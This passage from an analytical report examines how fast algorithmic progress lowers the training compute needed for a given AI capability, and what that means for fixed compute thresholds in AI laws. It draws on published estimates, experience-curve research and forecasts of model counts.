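| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining only | Scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, updated data) |
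| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and a larger group, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 (95% intervals across model families) |
| The same study | Mostly pretraining | Direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 (spread of results) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Finished models, including post-training | Cheapest model at each score | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (80% interval around a guess of 20) |
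| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Ho's judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

In the 2025 study by Ho's group, changing only the statistical method, to ordinary regression, raised the estimate from 6-fold to 20-fold. It is hard to say which is right because companies rarely publish their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few cover both old and new models. Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This improvement implies a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in the GPT models without reasoning.

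*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. That summarizes the literature fairly, but the two ends measure different things. The threefold figure describes how well pretrained models predict text up to 2023, while the sixtyfold figure describes how quickly finished models caught up on benchmarks afterwards. Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three estimates are very close: the 2024 study's, one of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold figure based on falling prices. But the study's estimate describes text prediction, Amodei's is a guess, and the price-based figure describes the cost of using models.

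### Better data, and data from better models

Ho doubted his own best guess, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two networks don't differ enough to make that believable. Part of the gain probably comes from training on much better text, which is why Ho prefers the term "software progress".

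*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

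Those two factors multiply to 44, but the experimenters measured only a 1.57-fold gain a year for the newest recipe and newest data together, or about 15-fold over six years. They offer several reasons why this is below the threefold estimate. The models were too small to benefit from methods that matter mainly in large runs, all of them used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the chosen recipes may not have been the best of their years. The advantage of better data may also shrink with scale, because a large model has more capacity to absorb bad text and still gain from the quantity.

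The experiment also shows how the choice of benchmark affects the result. Models trained on The Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. The test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, for which patents and code help little. On a programming test, models trained on The Pile might have scored higher, which would have made the later dataset look like an improvement. Developers can also choose data to suit popular benchmarks, so estimates based on those benchmarks probably overstate progress on other tasks.

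Distillation raises the estimates further. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but making it required a trained BERT. The gain is still real for a regulator who wants to know when a given ability will become available below a threshold, because the stronger model already exists. Progress is likely to be slower for the leading developers, who have no stronger model to distill from. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

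### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had produced the gains. By their reading of the 2024 study, pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. The total gain stayed below 100 times even after they added everything else they could find in the literature.

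Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM in these experiments at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

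A difference in scaling laws explains the pattern. If loss, apart from the part that no model can remove, falls as C^(−b), and the new design has a larger b than the old one, then

efficiency gain = constant × C^(b_new / b_old − 1)

If b is larger by 0.25, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. A developer who trained the same transformer with more compute each year would appear to make steady algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, but would make none compared with the previous year's transformer.

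Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the scale of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out. Developers were also raising their compute budgets every year, so the progress that earlier studies recorded over time may have come largely from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale.

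The experiments behind this result used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation from the largest runs to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude. A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the experiments left out, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues also relied on rough figures from the literature for the gains from better data and did not study post-training. Their result is good evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale, but weaker evidence about how large the gains were at 10^23 FLOP.

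The finding means that algorithmic progress has been much slower than threefold a year for a university group that trains models with 10^19 FLOP. It is less reassuring about developers just below a legal threshold. A company that trains with 5 × 10^24 FLOP uses much less compute than the leading laboratories but more than the 2023 scale in the study, so it should benefit from nearly all of these inventions.

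Such a company does differ from the leaders in that it can't keep increasing its compute without crossing the threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so at that scale the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient.

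The lower figure applies to a developer who stays under a fixed threshold. The gap between the two figures is modest when a company measures progress every year, and Davidson guesses that companies do something like this. The gap is much larger in studies that compare models a decade apart, because training runs grew so much in between.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

None of these estimates covers 2026, when pretraining itself seems to have sped up. Pachocki published losses for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The losses are measured as log-perplexity, the average over tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

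Cotra and Denain, at METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The first rate raises p, the typical probability of the correct token, by about 2% a year, and the second raises it by about 17%. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

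Calculating a rate of algorithmic progress from this would require the training compute of the 13 models, which OpenAI hasn't published. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or better methods, and the curve shows only their combined effect. As a rough comparison, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and at the new rate loss falls by about four times that in nine months. If each drop of 0.028 required just three times as much compute, four drops would require 81 times as much. Unless OpenAI had a lot of unused computing capacity, some of the fall must have come from better methods or data.

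There may have been some algorithmic progress during the slow period. gw (2026), a commenter who replied to METR in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to gw, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once in a model known as Spud, and quickly scaled up the result with compute that had become available in the meantime. This fits an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If gw is right, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. From late 2022 to November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the rate of the slow period and a third of the rate of the fast one.

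METR found that Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct, partly because they had already been falling before then, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was, making the early part of the curve too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

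Puzzlingly, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, both broad measures of capability, shows a matching acceleration in early 2026. In a research note of December 5, described by Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's progress may then have shifted from better use of long outputs to better pretraining, without much change in total progress. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

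Better pretraining can therefore also weaken a fixed threshold, because it would keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability even if self-training stopped improving. The part of the recent fall that came from larger training runs does not weaken the threshold in this way, because the laws count that compute in full. There is also little reason to expect either rate to stay constant. Lorica writes that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

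### Counting post-training twice

Forecasters who combine these estimates with the gains from self-training have to check what each one already includes, or they may count the same gain twice. Suppose that better pretraining cuts the required compute threefold each year and better post-training cuts it threefold again. A researcher who compares finished models will measure a ninefold reduction, because the models' scores reflect both. If a forecaster then multiplies by another three for self-training, the estimate becomes 27-fold a year. After two years, the forecast reduction is 729-fold, nine times the correct figure of 81-fold.

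The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training, so a forecaster can add a separate term for it. MIRI's estimates and Ho's tenfold guess already include post-training, so adding a term to them would count it twice and overstate progress. Adding a post-training rate from 2025 to a pretraining rate from 2026 would also overstate progress if METR's explanation is right, since the two kinds of progress were fastest at different times. Epoch AI lists only one published yearly rate for post-training, a threefold figure in Anthropic's safety policy that the company calls informal and doesn't explain.

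A study can overstate algorithmic progress if it uses the scores of finished models but counts only their pretraining compute. Suppose an older model had almost no reinforcement learning, and a newer one matches its score with a tenth of the pretraining compute plus the same amount again for reinforcement learning. The study would report a tenfold gain, but the newer model used a fifth of the older one's total compute, so the real gain is fivefold. The error was small when post-training used one or two percent of total compute, and it grows as laboratories devote a larger share to reinforcement learning.

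Estimates also depend on which years a study covers. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models improved performance on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would, and that on some tests the improvement was as large as the transformer's. Averaged over one year, that single step gives a rate of tenfold a year, but over two years it gives 3.2-fold a year. MIRI's data, from 2023 to 2025, include the arrival of reasoning models, so extrapolating its rate assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of that size.

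## Experience curves and the falling cost of a given capability

The argument against a fixed compute threshold depends on the assumption that gains from self-training will continue at a predictable rate. Engineers and economists have long forecast how the costs of aircraft, transistors and solar panels fall, and they use two simple rules. One ties the fall in cost to how much an industry has produced, and the other to the passage of time. Both rules have worked reasonably well, but they are difficult to apply to self-training.

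### Two rules for falling costs

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by the same fraction every time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, generalises this to other products:

cost = c0 × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the number of units produced so far, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly cost falls. The share by which cost falls with each doubling is the learning rate:

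learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. Planners also use the formula for products that have little production history. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name Moore's law for any cost that falls by a constant fraction each year:

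cost = c0 × e^(−m × t)

Here t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline. The two laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law held for self-training, and experience caused the gains, developers who did less self-training would improve more slowly. Under Moore's law, the gains would come at the same rate however much self-training developers did.

The laws are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate r, so that it equals e^(r × t). Substituting this into Moore's law turns it into Wright's law with

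b = m / r

An industry with steadily growing output and steadily falling costs therefore fits both laws equally well, whatever makes its costs fall. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

### How well the rules have forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

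The errors grew with the length of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error typically rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, they used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to project that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

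Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on Moore's law and made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead. Each used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They treated cost as a random walk with a trend, in which every year's surprise carries over into all later years. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is

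K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K measures how much the yearly change in cost varies, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is now the number of past yearly changes in the estimate. The τ term comes from unpredictable changes in cost over the forecast period, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend with limited data. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

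The study started with 66 technologies but kept only the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. It excluded nuclear power, for example, which had become more expensive. The test therefore measures how well a forecaster can extend an existing cost decline, but not how well one can predict whether a new technology will get cheaper.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied a version of this test to Wright's law, using 51 products and assuming that the forecaster already knew future output. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. Cumulative output had grown so smoothly for most products that knowing it added little to knowing the date.

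Neither law reliably errs in one direction. In a 2021 test on six energy technologies, described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), both laws and a panel of experts predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency to predict faster cost reductions than occurred.

### The price of a test score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, it finds the cheapest model that could reach it at each date since 2023. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the trend back to late 2021.

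Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. That is roughly 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest when models have only recently reached a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

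They calculate that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as compute, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. These ratios make sense only on a logarithmic scale, so they are easier to read as halving times. A price that falls 13-fold a year halves every 3.2 months. By the same ratios, the price of DNA sequencing halved about every 13 months, compute every 19 months, batteries every 5 years and electricity every 15 years.

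These figures track the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train one, and the two can move in opposite directions. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of that size trained on 100 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the additional text made up for the smaller size, users would get the same capability for a quarter of the compute per token, but the developer would have used 25% more compute in training. The 13-fold figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of the yearly reductions in training compute discussed in the previous section.

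Other ways of measuring the price give much slower declines than a 13-fold fall, which is a drop of 92%. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a fall of about 70% a year.

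Much of the difference comes from which models the researchers followed. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The units also differ, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate. Zhu also reports that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

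### From a price to a learning rate

Wright's law needs a figure for output as well as price. Suppose that the cumulative output of AI services grows tenfold a year while the price of a given capability falls 13-fold. Then

b = ln 13 / ln 10 ≈ 1.11

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−1.11) ≈ 54%

This learning rate is far above that of most products. The exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimated correspond to learning rates of 47% for hard disks, 44% for transistors, 23% for solar panels and 5% for wind turbines. The median across their 51 products is about 34%.

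Seven of the 51 had an exponent above 1.1, but none of them was a fast-moving technology. One was isopropyl alcohol, with a learning rate of 69%. Its cost fell by less than 4% a year, but its exponent was high because that rate is divided by the growth in cumulative output, which was only about 2% a year. A high learning rate can therefore reflect either slow growth in output or rapid progress.

The example assumes tenfold growth, and there are several candidates for the real figure. Weekly token volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, rose from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about 35-fold a year, and if output keeps growing exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists much slower growth, 4.6-fold in a year, for the capacity of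 the world's chips to run AI agents. The table shows the learning rate for each combination of output growth and price decline.

| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Price falls 40% a year (Zhu) | Price falls 70% a year (Zhang and colleagues) | Price falls 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-fold (tokens on OpenRouter) | 9% | 21% | 39% |
| 10-fold (assumed) | 14% | 30% | 54% |
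| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | 21% | 42% | 69% |

The results range from just above the figure for wind turbines to well above the figure for hard disks. I wouldn't rely heavily on any single cell, including the 54%.

Even a well-measured learning rate wouldn't show that experience had caused the fall in price because, as Lafond and colleagues warn, a lower price also increases demand. Suppose that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to output, and that customers use about 0.9% more for each 1% cut in price. Usage then grows by a factor of 13^0.9 ≈ 10 a year. Price and output would fit an experience curve with b = 1.11 perfectly, even though producing more had done nothing to lower the price. Demand has responded to lower prices in practice. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes an explosion of demand after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 at roughly a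 tenth of prevailing inference costs.

### Why the price fell

*Photons = Tokens* attributes a thousandfold fall in price between November 2021 and late 2024 to six factors:

- better chips
- less precise arithmetic, which makes a model cheaper to run
- more efficient software
- smaller models that perform as well as larger ones
- better training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback
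- competition from open models, which reduced profit margins

It doesn't say how much each contributed. Chips probably account for less than half of the more recent fall. If compute gets cheaper a sixth as fast as AI does, as in Roodman and Bye's comparison, its price falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Everything else would then account for a factor of about 8.5 a year.

Smaller and better-trained models probably account for much of the remainder. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models hardly changed and that the index fell when new models arrived. Half of the total decline occurred in two months of 2025: February, when the arrivals included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September, when they included the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on OpenRouter, where developers changed the price of a closed model in fewer than 5% of months.

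Workers in Wright's factories became better at building aeroplanes, whereas AI companies have mostly replaced their models with new ones that do the same job for less. The companies may also have become better at running their existing models, for example through more efficient software, but those savings would have gone into profit margins rather than lower posted prices. A low launch price can also come from a company's willingness to lose money. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are subsidising users and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

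Roodman and Bye suggest that the price decline slows over time because of competition. A company can charge a premium while only its model reaches a certain score, and it loses the premium as rivals catch up. An experience curve could produce the same slowdown if experience is measured as the cumulative output of only those models at or above that score. That total starts near zero, so it doubles very quickly at first and more slowly later. The price data alone can't show which explanation is right.

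### Applying a curve to self-training

No published study seems to fit an experience curve to post-training or self-training. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) comes fairly close, but it fits the cost of solving problems to time rather than cumulative output, and it covers finished models. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. On simpler tasks and tests of knowledge, it usually dropped sharply, then levelled off.

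*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares planning the training of a language model to using Wright's curve, "with tokens in place of aircraft". Scaling laws have the same mathematical form as Wright's curve, but they describe how one model improves as its developer spends more compute on it. The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also describes this. An experience curve for self-training would have to show how the cost of a given improvement falls from one project to the next.

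Fitting an experience curve requires deciding what counts as output, and the learning rate depends on that choice. For example, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given improvement halved between the two. If output is counted in models, cumulative output doubled, and the learning rate is 50%. If it is counted in tasks, cumulative output grew 26-fold, or 4.7 doublings, and the learning rate is 14%. Counting tokens, graded answers or FLOP would give other rates. It is also unclear whose output should count, since companies learn from each other's papers and open models.

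Even with an agreed unit, the effect of output on cost would be hard to separate from the effect of time. Nagy and colleagues note that distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's requires enough cases in which production doesn't grow exponentially, and their database had none. Large-scale self-training of language models is only a few years old, and laboratories have increased it throughout that time. A useful test would compare developers that kept expanding their self-training with others that had to hold it constant, but few companies publish the necessary figures.

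The product also keeps changing. Farmer and Lafond call the search for units that stay the same over time a "ubiquitous problem" in technology forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a fairly good unit, while a television set is a bad one because televisions have improved so much. A fixed benchmark score looks more like a kilowatt-hour, but its meaning changes if the questions leak into training data. Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have this problem. The ranking of models stayed almost identical, but the estimated price decline shrank by more than half under two of the three statistical treatments.

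Each self-training project may also start from a different base model. Better base models gain more, so a developer could appear to be getting better at self-training when only its pretraining had improved. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* cites an older objection by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie that there is no general learning curve because everything depends on what the learner has already experienced. In the paper's theory, a learner improves exponentially when all the situations it meets are alike, and follows a power law like Wright's when many of them are rare. Self-training might then follow differently shaped curves for school mathematics and long software projects.

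If a forecaster borrowed a learning rate from another industry, the forecast would depend on which industry they chose. After ten doublings of output, cost falls by a factor of 1.6 at the rate for wind turbines and by a factor of about 550 at the rate for hard disks.

Lafond and colleagues left DNA sequencing out of their test because they had no production data for it. Farmer and Lafond could include it because forecasting with Moore's law requires only costs and dates. Self-training also lacks production data, so a forecaster has to rely on the trend over time, with very few years of data.

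Such a trend would probably be less reliable than those for older technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall faster also fluctuate more, and they fitted this relationship with both a straight line and a power law. For a price that falls 13-fold a year, with the trend estimated from three yearly changes, the typical error in the next year's forecast would be a factor of about 10 using the straight line and about 3 using the power law. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, because the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, became only 2.3 times cheaper a year. Even with the smaller error, a forecast of another 13-fold fall would be compatible with an actual fall of anywhere from about 4-fold to 40-fold.

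## What a fixed threshold will catch in later years

Models trained with the same number of operations become more capable every year, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. A rough forecast of what a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will catch depends on how fast that requirement falls and how much post-training lowers it further.

### How far the requirement falls

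Take the capability that a developer could get from a 10^26 FLOP training run at some starting date. After t years, a developer can match it with

compute needed = 10^26 / (a^t × g)

Here a is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, for which the main published estimates run from 3 to 60, and g is a one-off gain from post-training, such as the factors of 5 to 20 that Epoch AI reported for single enhancements. A forecaster has to exclude from g any gains that a already includes. The table applies the formula over three years. The rates of 2 and 50 are the ends of the range that Anson Ho gave around his guess of 10, and 16 is MIRI's median. These rates already include post-training gains, so g is 1 in those rows.

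| a | g | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 10 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Enough at once |
| 10 | 1 | 10^23 FLOP | 1 year |
| 16 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |
| 50 | 1 | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

Over three years, the yearly rate a matters more than the post-training gain g because it compounds. Doubling g halves the compute needed, while doubling a cuts it to an eighth. Over shorter periods, a large one-off gain can matter more. After one year, the compute needed is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with a = 3 and g = 10, but 10^25 FLOP with a = 10 and no post-training gain. The two requirements are equal after about 23 months. If developers find another gain of that size every year, those gains should be counted in a.

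Uncertainty about *a* also accounts for most of the forecast's width. The compute needed after three years varies by a factor of almost 16,000 between *a* = 2 and *a* = 50.

The bottom of that range is hard to believe. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 8 × 10^20 FLOP in about three weeks. Pretraining a model with only 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 300 times as much compute. The formula is probably wrong here because it applies one rate of progress at every scale, although many methods help large runs more than small ones. The forecast is therefore more reliable close to the threshold than far below it.

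President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, so a three-year forecast from that date describes the present. With a = 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, use the same number, but measured by capability, their threshold is about 27 times as high as the order's was in 2023.

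### Models that have fallen behind

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. As chips become cheaper and more plentiful, more developers can afford a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and many of their models will be well behind the best ones at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will release above each threshold by the end of 2028.

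The projection starts from the total compute that the world devotes to AI and assumes that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3-fold, the growth in recorded training compute between 2017 and 2023. The projection assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to running finished models.

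Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of the training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for six models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. A program drew random models in each size class until it had used up that class's share, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran this 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division among sizes and the share that goes to the largest run.

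The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released by the end of each year, and the last column counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
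| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The number of models near the frontier stays almost constant while the totals above the fixed thresholds keep growing. Subtracting the medians gives about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, of which about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. By this estimate, more than two-thirds of the models that cross the EU's threshold that year would be far behind the leaders in compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the share would be a little over half.

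The number of models that a law covers could be lower or higher than these counts. European rules don't apply to a model offered only in China, and they may not apply to image and video generators. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. The database behind the forecast also lists only notable models, so it leaves some out, though probably few of the largest.

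Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This was a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. For the end of 2024, the median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025, Epoch AI's count was about 30, including 2 models above 10^26 FLOP, roughly on course for the year-end forecast.

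The forecast now looks too high at 10^26 FLOP. Its interval for the end of 2026 starts at 12 models, while the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote of "only a handful" above that level. That phrase is weak evidence against a statistical forecast, but Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 also suggests the forecast is too high, because it put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. The method assumes that laboratories keep using most of their training compute for the largest models, as they did before 2024. If they now use more of it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning on smaller models, fewer runs will cross the threshold than forecast, even if total compute grows as fast as expected.

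### More developers, and better models at the top

Better methods allow more developers to reach a given level of performance, and they allow each developer, including the largest, to achieve more with the compute it has. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in a 2023 paper on compute efficiency.

Suppose a large company trains its models with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 10^25, and new methods make both companies ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now match the larger one's previous model. The larger company's next model is as good as one that would have taken 10^27 FLOP before, so the company keeps the same lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that developers with a lot of compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that smaller developers will reach the same capabilities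 later.

Better methods do little to undermine a threshold meant to catch the frontier as long as everyone adopts them, because the developers with the most compute still have the best models. Growth in compute makes such a threshold obsolete. The largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. At that pace, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP after three years to keep the same ratio to the largest run.

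A threshold meant to catch a fixed danger has to fall instead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist, so the threshold has to keep pace with the falling compute needed for that ability. With a = 3, it would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. That is less than a thousandth of what the other purpose requires, so a single number that serves both purposes at first will soon serve neither very well.

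The laws mix both purposes. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its target is relative. The American states define catastrophic risk by fixed numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, which do not change as the best models improve. California's Legislature, however, also wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems.

The delay between the two effects gives regulators time to study the leading developer's model and prepare defences. A dangerous ability that first appears in a 10^26 FLOP model comes within reach of a developer with 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years if a = 3, or after one year if a = 10. If that developer's compute also grows fourfold a year, the delay with a = 3 shrinks to about 11 months.

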